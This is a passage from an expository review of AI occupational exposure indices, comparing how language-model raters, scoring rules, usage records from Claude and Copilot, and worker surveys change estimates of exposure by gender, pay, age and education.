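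Its figures for occupations show that the relative gap depends on the cut-off. Among female-dominated occupations, 29% are exposed to some degree, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones, a ratio of 1.8. In the highest exposure categories, the shares are 16% and 3%, a ratio of more than five. The gap is 13 percentage points in both cases, though.

Of female-dominated occupations, 29% are exposed and 16% are in the highest exposure categories. For male-dominated occupations, the figures are 16% and 3%. The lower exposed categories therefore contain 13% of each group, and the whole difference comes from the highest categories, where clerical jobs are concentrated. Including the lower categories reduces the ratio between the two groups, but the gap stays at 13 percentage points.

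These percentages are based on few occupations. People Matters, a business news site, reports that the ILO classed 82 occupations as female-dominated, 89 as male-dominated, and the rest as mixed. The highest categories would then contain about 13 female-dominated occupations and three male-dominated ones, so reclassifying two or three of them would change the ratio considerably.

In the 2025 version of the index, employed women in high-income countries were 2.7 times as likely as employed men to work in occupations in the top exposure band, though more than 90% of the women worked outside it.

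## How the answer changes with the rater and the scoring rule

Brookings' 2024 finding that women are more exposed than men relies on GPT-4's rating of each task, and the ILO's index also started from a language model's scores. Three recent studies keep the tasks the same but change the model that rates them, its instructions, or the rule for combining the ratings, to test how much such results depend on these choices.

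### One rubric, several models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* to identical tasks with several language models. Mean exposure was 3.6 times as high under the most generous model as under the strictest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. The models were GPT-4, ChatGPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*

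Accounts of the study disagree about what its range of 14% to 51% measures. Northwestern describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, describes it as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Northwestern's version fits the paper, which reports a 3.6-fold spread in mean exposure, the same as the ratio of 51 to 14. The share of occupations counted as high-risk varies far more, from 3% under one model to 51% under another.

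Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranks them much lower. The models disagree similarly about advertising managers and chief executives. All three are well-paid jobs, so the choice of model could affect how steeply estimated exposure rises with pay.

The figure of 57% is hard to judge without knowing how often each model calls a task exposed. Suppose that every label is a yes or a no, and that two models label 14% and 51% of tasks as exposed. They must then disagree on at least 37% of tasks, so their agreement cannot exceed 63%. If each chose its tasks at random, they would agree on

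$$0.14\times 0.51+0.86\times 0.49=0.49$$

of them. Agreement of 57% would lie between these limits and imply a correlation of only about 0.22. Two such models would differ in how strict they are and also in which tasks they pick out.

Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes changed over time for more and less exposed groups. The estimates for individuals differed by a factor of 2.4. At county level, changing the rater moved the estimate from negative and statistically significant to positive but not statistically significant.

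Stricter scoring by one model cannot by itself explain the change of sign. Adding a constant to every score leaves a regression slope unchanged, and doubling every score halves the slope but keeps its sign. The models must therefore have disagreed about how exposed some jobs are relative to others. Yin's opinion piece describes the county result as employment losses under one model and gains under another. This overstates the evidence for gains, because the positive estimate is statistically insignificant, so it is also compatible with no change or a small loss.

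### How much credit to give for tools that AI still needs

Mouchel and colleagues changed the scoring rule as well as the raters. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks. The rubric describes a 2026 system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software.

The models rated every task with and without context. The context was up to five relevant passages from news and research, O\*NET data on working conditions, and an instruction to split the task into parts and base the label on the part that takes the most time. Mouchel and colleagues then averaged the seven ratings, once with equal weights and once with weights fitted to records of how people use Claude, which they call calibration.

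| Version | Mean task score | US workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratings from 2023 | 0.348 | 36.2 million (27.7%) |
| Seven models, no context, equal weights | 0.465 | 69.0 million (52.8%) |
| Seven models, no context, calibrated | 0.377 | 49.9 million (38.2%) |
| Seven models, context, equal weights | 0.311 | 39.0 million (29.9%) |
| Seven models, context, calibrated | 0.257 | 30.1 million (23.0%) |

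The same seven models thus put anywhere from 23% to 53% of workers above the cut-off. All five versions use an integration credit of 0.5. If $p_j$ is the share of occupation $j$'s work that AI could speed up on its own, $q_j$ the share that would need further software or vision tools, and $\delta$ the integration credit, the occupation's score is

$$x_j=p_j+\delta\,q_j.$$

An invented insurance clerk has $p=0.15$ and $q=0.80$, and an invented copywriter has $p=0.40$ and $q=0.10$. The copywriter is more exposed at zero credit (0.40 against 0.15), but the clerk is more exposed at a credit of 0.5 (0.55 against 0.45). The clerk's score passes the 0.5 cut-off once the credit exceeds about 0.44, while the copywriter's never does.

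Mouchel and colleagues recalculated their results for credits from 0 to 1. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Integration credit | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Context, equal weights | Context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

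Under the 2023 ratings, the count of exposed workers changes most when the credit for tasks that depend on further tools is near its conventional value of 0.5. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 adds 51 million workers, about two-fifths of the workforce in these data. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in the classes that depend on further tools, whereas the newer models, when given context, put only 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven newer models found more tasks that AI could speed up on its own than GPT-4 did.

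The calibrated index therefore counts more workers as exposed than the 2023 ratings do at a credit of 0 or 0.25, and fewer at 0.5 or above. The credit, which Eloundou and colleagues chose by convention, determines whether exposure appears to have risen or fallen since 2023. It also affects how similarly the two indices rank occupations. Their rank correlation is 0.92 at a credit of 0.5, but only 0.54 at 0.

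Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right credit for exposure that needs further tools, because the credit expresses how much unrealised potential should count. *Nine Raters, One Index*, the British study by Henseke, Davies and colleagues, does estimate a value from workers' reports of using AI. It measures how strongly reported use rises with exposure that needs further tools, relative to how strongly it rises with exposure that does not. For the study's main rater, this ratio is 0.335, with a standard error of 0.127. The estimates for six of the nine raters are compatible with 0.5, but the estimate for one model is 2.04. Replacing 0.5 with each rater's own estimate hardly changes how well the index predicts AI use.

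This exercise can show which credit best matches use in 2023–24, but an index may be meant for something else. An agency planning retraining for the next ten years has reason to give more credit to software that firms have not built yet than a researcher describing work today would.

### Why calibration lowers the scores of low-paid jobs most

The scoring choices also affect how exposure varies with pay. The table compares the lowest-paid and highest-paid fifths of US workers, with the integration credit set to 0.5.

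| | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Context, equal weights | Context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid fifth, mean exposure | 0.177 | 0.127 | 0.086 |
| Best-paid fifth, mean exposure | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.418 |
| Ratio | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Difference | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The ratio rises from 2.8 to 4.9, but the difference is nearly the same at the two ends of the table. Calibration lowers exposure by a similar amount in both groups, which is a much larger proportional reduction for the group that starts near zero. The change is clearest in the share of workers above the 0.5 cut-off, which falls from 4.7% under the 2023 ratings to 0.5% under the calibrated index in the lowest-paid fifth, but rises in the best-paid fifth.

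Calibration has this effect because Mouchel and colleagues choose the weights that bring the weighted average of the seven models' scores closest to recorded Claude use, task by task. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. Only 7.6% of the tasks have any recorded use, so the target is mostly zeros and its mean is 0.067. The strictest model, Qwen3, has a mean score of 0.205, so no weighted average of the models can have a lower mean. The fit gives Qwen3 slightly more than half the weight.

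In an invented example, Claude use is 0.6 for writing a market report and 0 for answering a shop customer's question about stock. A strict model scores the tasks 0.50 and 0.05, and a generous model scores them 0.70 and 0.30. Both are off by 0.10 on the report, but on the shop task the strict model is off by only 0.05 and the generous one by 0.30, so the fit favours the strict model. Using the strict model alone instead of an equal mixture of the two lowers the report's score from 0.60 to 0.50 and the shop task's from 0.175 to 0.05.

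This would be an improvement if AI could not help with the shop task. But a zero in the records may also mean that shop staff do not use Claude, or use another company's product. Claude's users are concentrated in computing, mathematics and other knowledge work, so zeros are more common in low-paid jobs for reasons that may have little to do with what AI can do. Mouchel and colleagues give a zero less weight when the seven models rate the task as exposed. This limits the problem but makes the correction depend partly on the ratings it is supposed to correct.

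In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) ran the same analysis of employment after ChatGPT's release on usage data from different platforms. The estimate changed by a factor of 1.9, and data from the consumer and business versions of one company's service gave results with opposite signs.

Calibration raises the new index's correlation with Claude use across occupations only slightly, from 0.662 (with context and equal weights) to 0.686. The correlation for the 2023 ratings is 0.640. The calibrated index also puts 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use in the no-exposure class. Some of these tasks are classified correctly, since people may use AI for a task without halving the time it takes. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do. Even that version may understate exposure in low-paid work, because its news and research passages cover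 offices much better than warehouses or kitchens.

Mouchel and colleagues report no results by gender, but the calibrated index would probably show a smaller gender gap than Brookings found with GPT-4's ratings. Healthcare practitioners and office support, where women hold most of the jobs, are among the job families whose scores fall furthest from the 2023 ratings to the calibrated index. Construction and repair work, done mostly by men, already had low scores and could not fall much. Some office jobs rise instead, such as paralegals, who go from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21.

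### Nine raters and the gaps between British workers

*Nine Raters, One Index* tests whether differences between groups of workers depend on the rater. Nine models from three companies rated 44 general work activities, such as reading long documents or selling, separately for 25 broad occupational groups. The activities are weighted by how important workers in a national survey said each one was in their own job. A task counts as exposed if AI could save a quarter of the time, compared with half in the American rubric.

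The share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranges from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on which model rates them. The rankings vary much less, with rank correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92. Henseke and colleagues therefore compare groups by their average percentile in the exposure ranking.

| Comparison | Gap in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 0.04 |
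| Aged 30 to 59 compared with 20 to 29 | 6.9 to 7.8 |
| Aged 60 to 65 compared with 20 to 29 | 5.0 |
| Graduates compared with people with secondary qualifications | 25.3 |
| People below secondary level compared with the same group | −11.9 |

The gender gap is no more than two points in either direction in any model. The gap between white and ethnic minority workers is 3.7 points, just short of conventional statistical significance. Among workers in the same occupation, only a 2.7-point advantage for graduates remains distinguishable from zero.

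The education gap would probably remain if the rater changed, because all nine models broadly agree about the jobs behind it. Professionals and higher managers average the 69th percentile, and a combined group of clerical workers, lower managers and associate professionals averages the 65th. Skilled trades, care and sales workers average the 29th, and operatives, elementary and customer service workers average the 14th. Every model puts the two upper groups at least 31 points above the two lower ones.

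The four-point difference between the two upper groups is less certain, and two of the nine models reverse it. Many comparisons between women and men depend on this difference, because they depend on whether clerks are more exposed than managers, engineers and other professionals. The models agree that office work is more exposed than manual work, but they agree less about which office work is most exposed.

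None of the nine models' ratings show a large gender gap, so the choice of rater is probably not the main reason Brookings got a different result. Brookings counted workers above a cut-off, whereas the British study averaged ranks. The British ratings are also based on general activities within broad occupational groups, which may hide differences that O\*NET's specific tasks would reveal, such as those between a payroll clerk and an office manager. The two countries also have different mixes of jobs.

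### Where steadier rankings are not enough

Some other evidence supports the view that rankings are steadier than levels. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 score 17,951 tasks using a rubric about whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Across 894 occupations, Gemini's scores correlated at about 0.97 with each of the other two models' scores. The average occupation scored 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 under the three models, so the levels were also fairly close.

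According to Northwestern's account of Yin and colleagues' study, however, the models' rankings "barely correlate". The rubric may account for part of the difference. Yin and colleagues used the 2023 rubric, which assigns each task to a single class. Henseke and colleagues asked for the probability of each class, which allows for tasks that are partly exposed. When they had the same model use the 2023 rubric, its ratings correlated at only 0.57 with those it gave under their own rubric, lower than the correlation between any two different models under their rubric. The 2023 rubric also predicted workers' reported AI use slightly less well.

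Raising the time threshold, by contrast, lowers the scores but hardly changes the ranking. When Henseke and colleagues raised it from a quarter to half of the task time and kept the other instructions the same, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the rankings of workers before and after correlated at 0.91. A programme that helps everyone above 0.5 would therefore shrink by more than four-fifths, while one that helps the most exposed tenth would change much less.

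Rankings that agree well overall can also disagree on the part that matters in a particular analysis. Exposure to AI is high in many jobs that people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.82 across British occupations. As an illustration, suppose two models' scores correlate at 0.81 with each other and at 0.82 with the scope for remote work. After removing what remote work accounts for, the correlation between the two models is

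$$\frac{0.81-0.82^2}{1-0.82^2}=0.42.$$

Much of the models' agreement was therefore about which jobs suit remote work. Once a researcher controls for that, the result depends more on where the models differ.

In Henseke and colleagues' study of online job adverts, exposure ratings from all nine models at first linked higher exposure to fewer new adverts after 2022, relative to the period just before ChatGPT. When the study allowed jobs suited to remote work to follow a separate trend, the link became significantly positive under seven models and slightly negative under two. The pay results were more consistent. Under every model, pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to pay in less exposed ones, by 1.8% to 2.2% for occupations half the exposure ranking apart. But the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations had been narrowing since before ChatGPT, so agreement among the raters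 does not mean that AI was the cause.

### Why rating error is more than noise

Random errors in the scores would usually make a true relationship look weaker without reversing it, but Yin and colleagues found error that they call non-classical, meaning it does not behave like independent noise. Equitable Growth also warns that exposure scores depend on assumptions, including that a chatbot can judge its own capabilities.

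A simple model shows how such an error can change a result. Suppose employment growth depends on true exposure $x^*$, with effect $\beta$, and on the scope for remote work $z$, with effect $\gamma$. A rater overstates exposure in jobs suited to remote work, so the measured score is $x=x^*+\lambda z$. If $x^*$ and $z$ are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1 and the researcher leaves out $z$, the estimated effect of exposure is

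$$b=\frac{\beta+\lambda\gamma}{1+\lambda^2}.$$

If the true effect $\beta$ is −0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, a rater with a small bias of $\lambda=0.2$ gives an estimate of −0.19, while a rater with $\lambda=0.8$ gives +0.06. The workers and their jobs are the same in both cases, and a larger sample would make the estimates more precise without correcting the bias. If the rater's error were instead independent noise with a variance of 1, the estimate would be −0.15, which is too close to zero but has the right sign.

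If a model consistently overrates the exposure of paperwork, it also overstates the average exposure of any group that does a lot of it. Women's measured exposure then rises relative to that of men in manual jobs.

### Several raters, reported ranges and regular re-scoring

Using several models reduces the part of the error that differs between them. In the British study, the reliability of one model's ranking is 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the average of $m$ equally reliable raters, a standard formula gives

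$$R_m=\frac{m\,R_1}{1+(m-1)R_1},$$

which comes to 0.96 for nine models, the figure that Henseke and colleagues report. The models should come from different generations as well as different companies. Rankings from successive versions of Google's models agree about as poorly (0.745) as rankings from different companies (0.756), whereas repeated runs of one model agree much better, at 0.89 to 0.96.

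Errors that all the models share remain. The models may have learned the same public beliefs about which jobs AI will affect, and their agreement could then be mistaken for accuracy. The British index correlates about equally with the human ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (0.758) and with GPT-4's (0.753), so it does not simply reproduce judgments peculiar to language models. This offers only limited reassurance, because people may hold the same mistaken beliefs.

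Henseke and colleagues also checked the scores for demographic bias and found almost no difference by gender, age, ethnicity or education after controlling for workers' tasks and broad occupation. The index is built from those two things, so this check could not reveal a bias against a whole occupation in which most workers are women. Mouchel and colleagues propose a better test, in which people with experience of the occupations label a random sample of disputed tasks, but they have not validated their own index this way.

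The second remedy is to report a range of results. Yin recommends this in the opinion piece, and Mouchel and colleagues want indices used for policy to give their main figures under several plausible scoring rules. Henseke and colleagues go further and include the disagreement in their standard errors. They estimate each result once per model and combine the variances as

$$T=\bar W+\left(1+\frac1m\right)B,$$

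where $\bar W$ is the average sampling variance, $B$ is the variance of the estimates between models and $m$ is the number of models.

For the job adverts, after allowing for remote work, disagreement between the models makes up 98% of the total variance. The combined standard error is 0.069, but the standard error from sampling alone is about 0.01, so a study with one rater would have reported a standard error roughly seven times too small. For pay, disagreement between the models makes up only about 5% of the variance.

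These ranges depend on which models and rules a researcher includes, and a narrow range may only mean that the models are similar. A very wide range, such as 0.1% to 38% of jobs, is of little use for setting a budget. Ranges are more useful for comparing groups. Mouchel and colleagues find the best-paid fifth more exposed than the lowest-paid fifth in all five versions of their comparison, with ratios from 2.8 to 4.9, so the direction of that result is much more certain than its size.

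Ratings also go out of date, which regular re-scoring addresses. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the widely used scores from *GPTs are GPTs* describe what a language model could do in early 2023. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi had already called for periodic reassessment in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026). Their new index keeps every dated release, and the models re-rate a task only when its five most relevant passages change.

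A new score can differ from an old one because AI has improved or because the new rater is stricter. In the British study, mean exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then 0.29 when rated by three successive generations of Google's models, even though AI became more capable. With OpenAI's models as raters, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. Replacing the rater at every update would therefore produce a misleading trend. If the old and new models rated the same tasks using the same description of AI, the difference between their scores would show how much of a change comes from the rater.

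Newer models' training data may also include information about how people use AI. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, ratings shifted towards tasks that people often use Claude for, but Henseke and colleagues found no significant shift of this kind in the other five comparisons between model generations. The newer Gemini model may assess the tasks more accurately, or it may rate some tasks as more exposed because people commonly use AI for them.

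## Usage records and worker surveys: who is exposed and who uses AI

Usage records let researchers compare ratings of what AI could do with what people ask it to do. Two of the main usage-based indices come from companies that sell AI systems, Anthropic and Microsoft. Surveys also reach workers who use neither company's products.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built an index for Anthropic that they call observed exposure. It combines the task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* with records of Claude use from August and November 2025. The records cover conversations in the Claude app and requests that other companies' software sends to Claude. Mouchel and colleagues give the score of task $i$ as

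$$r_i=\mathbf{1}[u_i\ge 100]\times\mathbf{1}[\beta_i\ge 0.5]\times\alpha_i.$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first requires at least 100 recorded uses for work, about 0.0025% of all traffic. The second requires a rating of at least 0.5 in the 2023 study. The factor $\alpha_i$ ranges from 0.5, if people use Claude only as an assistant, to 1, if Claude does the task on its own. An occupation's score weights its tasks by working time, which Claude estimated.

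Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week entering invoices, 30% drafting replies and 30% training new colleagues, and that people often use Claude for all three. Claude enters the invoices on its own (a weight of 1) and assists with the replies (a weight of 0.5). It also assists with the training, but that task's 2023 rating is zero, so it adds nothing to the score. The clerk scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Without the condition on the 2023 rating, the score would be 0.70.

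Observed exposure therefore includes part of the index it might be used to check, so *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) classes it as a hybrid measure. If the 2023 ratings wrongly put a task at zero, comparing the two indices can never reveal the error, however often people use Claude for that task.

The raw usage records are a fairer test of the 2023 ratings, and the ratings do well on it. About 97% of recorded Claude use is for tasks that GPT-4 rated as exposed, although these are only about 56% of all tasks. Requiring a task to be rated as exposed therefore removes very little use overall, but it could still matter in occupations where few other tasks count.

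But many tasks with high ratings have little or no recorded use. Authorising drug refills is rated fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it. The ratings imply that language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical jobs, where observed exposure is 33%. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports averages across occupations of 31.5 for the 2023 ratings and 8.0 for observed exposure, on a scale of 100.

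Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers, are in occupations that score zero. Massenkoff and McCrory made several judgment calls, including the minimum number of uses and the extra weight for automation, but they report that other choices hardly change the ranking of jobs.

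Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose exposure score is zero, using US survey data from the three months before ChatGPT's release. It reports that the exposed group was 16 percentage points more likely to be female and earned 47% more on average. Its members were also older. The share of white workers was 11 percentage points higher than in the unexposed group, and the share of Asian workers was nearly double. In the exposed group, 17.4% had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group.

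The 16-point figure compares the exposed and unexposed groups and leaves out the 45% of workers in the middle, so it is not the gap between women's and men's average exposure. The pay gap is large partly because the unexposed group includes many low-paid kitchen and service workers. The exposed group mixes well-paid programmers, most of them men, with customer service and data entry staff. Its high share of women and its high average pay may therefore come partly from different workers, as the high share of men and high pay do in Webb's patent-based index.

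### Microsoft's applicability score

Microsoft's index is based on conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, rather than on the 2023 ratings. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 200,000 American conversations from January to September 2024. A language model classified each conversation using O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks and occur in many occupations.

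It matched the user's goal and the chatbot's action separately. If someone asks how to replace a tap, for example, the goal is a plumbing job but the chatbot's action is giving instructions. For each side, the score of occupation $j$ is

$$a_j=\sum_k \mathbf{1}[f_k\ge 0.0005]\;c_k\,s_k\,w_{jk}.$$

An activity $k$ counts if it makes up at least 0.05% of use ($f_k$). Its contribution is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task ($c_k$), times the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity ($s_k$), times the activity's importance in the occupation ($w_{jk}$). The final score averages the two sides.

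An activity with a weight of 0.6, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5 would add 0.24 to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold because it distinguishes well between occupations, so the scores are more useful for ranking jobs than for estimating how much of a job AI can do.

The score correlates only weakly with wages (0.13), although its correlation with the 2023 task ratings is 0.73. Averages by job family, which Yin and Ogut calculated from Microsoft's data, help explain the weak correlation with wages. Sales (0.29) and office support (0.26) score close to computing (0.30), while management and legal work score only about 0.14. Many sales and office jobs do not require a degree, and most legal jobs do, so these averages also do not show a steep rise with education.

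The scores do not clearly show whether women or men are more exposed either. Women hold most of the jobs in both office support, which scores high, and healthcare support, which has the lowest score, 0.05.

An occupation can score high even if its workers do not use Copilot, because many occupations share the same activities. A student's or customer's conversation with Copilot can raise the score of a job that person does not do. This may be why food preparation jobs (0.17) score above healthcare practitioners (0.12).

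Data from workplaces avoid some of this problem. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applies the score to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a version for organisations, and puts computing at 0.64 and arts, design and media at 0.55. These figures are about twice those from the free chatbot. The level of the score depends heavily on the threshold and on who the users are, so the difference does not mean that AI became twice as useful.

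### Whose work the records contain

Claude's usage records are not representative of the workforce. The table's figures come from Yin and Ogut, who compared Claude use in February 2026 with US employment, except for the last column, which comes from a national survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming in late 2024.

| Job family | Share of employment | Share of Claude app use | Share of Claude business use | Workers who say they use generative AI at work |
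|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 45.2% |
| Education | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 33.5% |
| Office support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Construction | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 20.4% (all manual jobs) |
| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 11.9% (all personal services) |

Computing occupations' share of Claude app use is 9.5 times their share of employment, while the same ratio for office support is 0.8. An exposure score proportional to this ratio would be about 12 times as high for computing, even if AI could do just as much of the work in office support.

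The same problem affects an index with a threshold. In a hypothetical firm with 50 programmers and 150 clerks, AI could speed up four tasks in each job. Forty programmers and 15 clerks use Claude, and each makes 20 requests, spread evenly over the four tasks in their job. Each programming task has 200 recorded uses, and each clerical task has 75.

With a threshold of 100 requests, all the programmers' tasks count and none of the clerks' do, although AI could help equally with both jobs. If the clerks made a third more requests, each of their tasks would reach 100 and their score would jump from zero to the programmers' level. More data from the same users would not fix this if the threshold rose in proportion, as a threshold set at a fixed share of traffic would.

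To see how much the choice of usage data affects research on employment, Yin and Ogut ran the same difference-in-differences analysis with each source. The analysis uses 13.1 million survey records of US workers from 2015 to 2024 and measures changes after 2022.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points in the first release of data from the Claude app and 0.22 points in the latest, a reported ratio of 1.9. The estimate from Copilot data was between the two, at 0.19 points. Much of the instability in the estimates therefore occurs within one company's product, as its users and their requests change.

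Yin and Ogut also compared use of the Claude app with business use of Claude, combining each with the 2023 task ratings. The app data gave falls in employment of 0.08 to 0.10 points, while the business data gave rises of 0.02 to 0.06. None of the rises is statistically distinguishable from zero, so they are weak evidence that exposure raised employment. The rises also depend on how the index is built, since shares of business conversations without the task ratings gave negative and statistically significant estimates.

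The measures also disagree about particular groups. The estimate for women is positive with the business data and negative with the four other measures Yin and Ogut compared. The estimate for workers under 25 is positive with Anthropic's index and negative with Copilot's.

### Reweighting to the national workforce

Yin and Ogut propose to correct for the mix of users by dividing each occupation's score by its over-representation in the records:

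$$\tilde{x}_j=\frac{x_j}{\psi_j},\qquad \psi_j=\frac{\text{share of conversations}_j}{\text{share of employment}_j}.$$

Reweighting shrinks the estimated fall in employment by 93% for Anthropic's index, from 0.139 to 0.010 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, the estimate shrinks by 42%, from 0.191 to 0.110 points, and remains statistically significant. Reweighting also shifts the top of the Anthropic ranking from well-paid specialists to large occupations with moderate or low pay. Statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries are near the top of the original ranking, while customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead the reweighted one.

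The correction works if a score is proportional to an occupation's share of conversations, which is how Yin and Ogut describe Anthropic's index. Massenkoff and McCrory instead describe a threshold, which can make the correction go wrong. In the invented firm, programmers make 73% of the requests but are 25% of the workers, so $\psi$ is 2.9 for them and 0.36 for clerks. Dividing the threshold scores by $\psi$ lowers the programmers' score from 1 to 0.34, which is too low, and leaves the clerks' score at 0. The 93% figure shows that the employment estimate is sensitive to the mix of users, but it may overstate how much of the estimate the mix explains.

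Matching conversations to tasks introduces another error, because the records contain requests but not users' job titles. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick and colleagues in which more than 15% of ChatGPT chats fall under editing written materials or documents. Only 1.6% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. A manager who asks a chatbot to tidy up a report may be counted toward editors' exposure. This could partly explain why management accounts for so little Claude use even though 45% of managers say they use generative AI at work.

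### What workers report in surveys

Surveys avoid both problems by asking a sample of workers directly, but their results depend on what counts as use. In a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026, 50% said they used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). In a different survey series, use of generative AI for work was 45.2% in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*).

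That second survey also estimates that workers used generative AI in 6.3% of all working hours and that it saved them 2.2% of their total hours. If users and non-users work equally long hours, users spent about 14% of their working time using it and saved roughly two hours in a 40-hour week. AI use can therefore be widespread while changing most people's work fairly little.

Use of AI varies greatly between jobs and does not closely follow the task ratings. The 2023 ratings classed 90% of office and administrative work as exposed to language models, but only 18.5% of office workers reported using generative AI at work in late 2024, a slightly smaller share than in manual jobs. Managers were more than twice as likely as office workers to use it.

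Records of Claude use show a similar shortfall in office work. *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared seven exposure scores with Claude use in 586 occupations. The scores ranked occupations by use moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.64, but none accounted for more than 13% of the variation in the amount of use. Claude use was far higher in computing jobs than their exposure would predict, and lower than predicted in office jobs as a group, including payroll clerks, legal secretaries and data entry keyers.

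Data entry keyers can have both low use and an observed exposure of 67% because the two measures count different things. Adhikari measured the amount of use in an early release of the data, while observed exposure counts a task in full once it passes the threshold and Claude does it automatically. Massenkoff and McCrory also included requests from companies' software, in which automated tasks are more common. A few automated systems could therefore give an occupation a high score even if hardly any of its workers use Claude.

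Adhikari attributes the low use in office jobs to rigid payroll and document systems, rules on data and restrictions on which tools staff may use. This is plausible, but errors in the exposure scores or office workers' use of other companies' products could produce the same result in this comparison.

*AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) also reports, from Gallup survey data, that employees who use AI are more likely to hold quality jobs already. A simple comparison of users' and non-users' pay would therefore overstate AI's benefit to users. Yin and Ogut likewise find that Claude's usage records overrepresent occupations with high pay and many graduates, and underrepresent those with many Black workers or workers with disabilities.

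The gap between women and men depends on whether a survey measures any use or frequent use. Pew Research Center found that similar shares of American women and men said they used chatbots in February 2026, but 27% of men used them every day, compared with 20% of women. Two years earlier, the share who used chatbots at all was 11 percentage points higher among men. These figures cover all adults and all purposes, so they do not show whether women and men in the same job use AI equally at work.

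### Higher exposure and lower use at the same time

Women can be more exposed than men because of the jobs they hold, but use AI less than men in the same jobs. An invented workforce of 100 women and 100 men illustrates this.

| | Clerks | Builders | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Women employed | 80 | 20 | Exposure 0.74 |
| Men employed | 30 | 70 | Exposure 0.34 |
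| Women who use AI | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| Men who use AI | 50% | 10% | 22% |

Women are more than twice as exposed as men, and slightly more of them use AI overall. Yet within each occupation, women use it less. If $s$ is the share of a group who work in an occupation and $u$ is the share of them who use AI, the overall gap in use splits into two parts:

$$U_W-U_M=\sum_j (s_{Wj}-s_{Mj})\,u_{Mj}+\sum_j s_{Wj}\,(u_{Wj}-u_{Mj}).$$

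Differences in the jobs women and men hold contribute +20 percentage points to the gap in AI use, and differences between women and men within the same jobs contribute −17, leaving an overall gap of 3 points. So even if women and men used AI equally across a whole country, they might not use it equally in the same jobs.

A clerk's risk of displacement depends on whether the employer can automate clerical tasks, not only on whether the clerk uses a chatbot. Office tasks make up 17.6% of business use of Claude, well above office work's share of employment, although few office workers reported using generative AI in the earlier survey. Companies may be automating office work through software that their clerks never operate, and an index built on workers' own use could miss this risk.

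The benefits of augmentation, by contrast, go mainly to people who use AI. In the example, 50% of male clerks and 30% of female clerks could save time with it or learn skills that help them find another job. Women would then face more of the risk because of their occupations, and they would benefit less because they use AI less.

How serious this is depends on why women use AI less. If their employers don't give them access, or they have had less training, they lose a benefit that men in the same job receive. If women and men with the same job title do different tasks, AI may be less useful for the women's tasks, and a single score for the occupation would overstate their exposure. Workers who use AI often may also be at risk, because their use may show an employer which tasks need fewer people. Yin and Ogut add that conversations with AI come from people who still do the work, so usage records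 can miss workers and tasks that AI has already displaced.

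## Gender, age and pay compared across the indices

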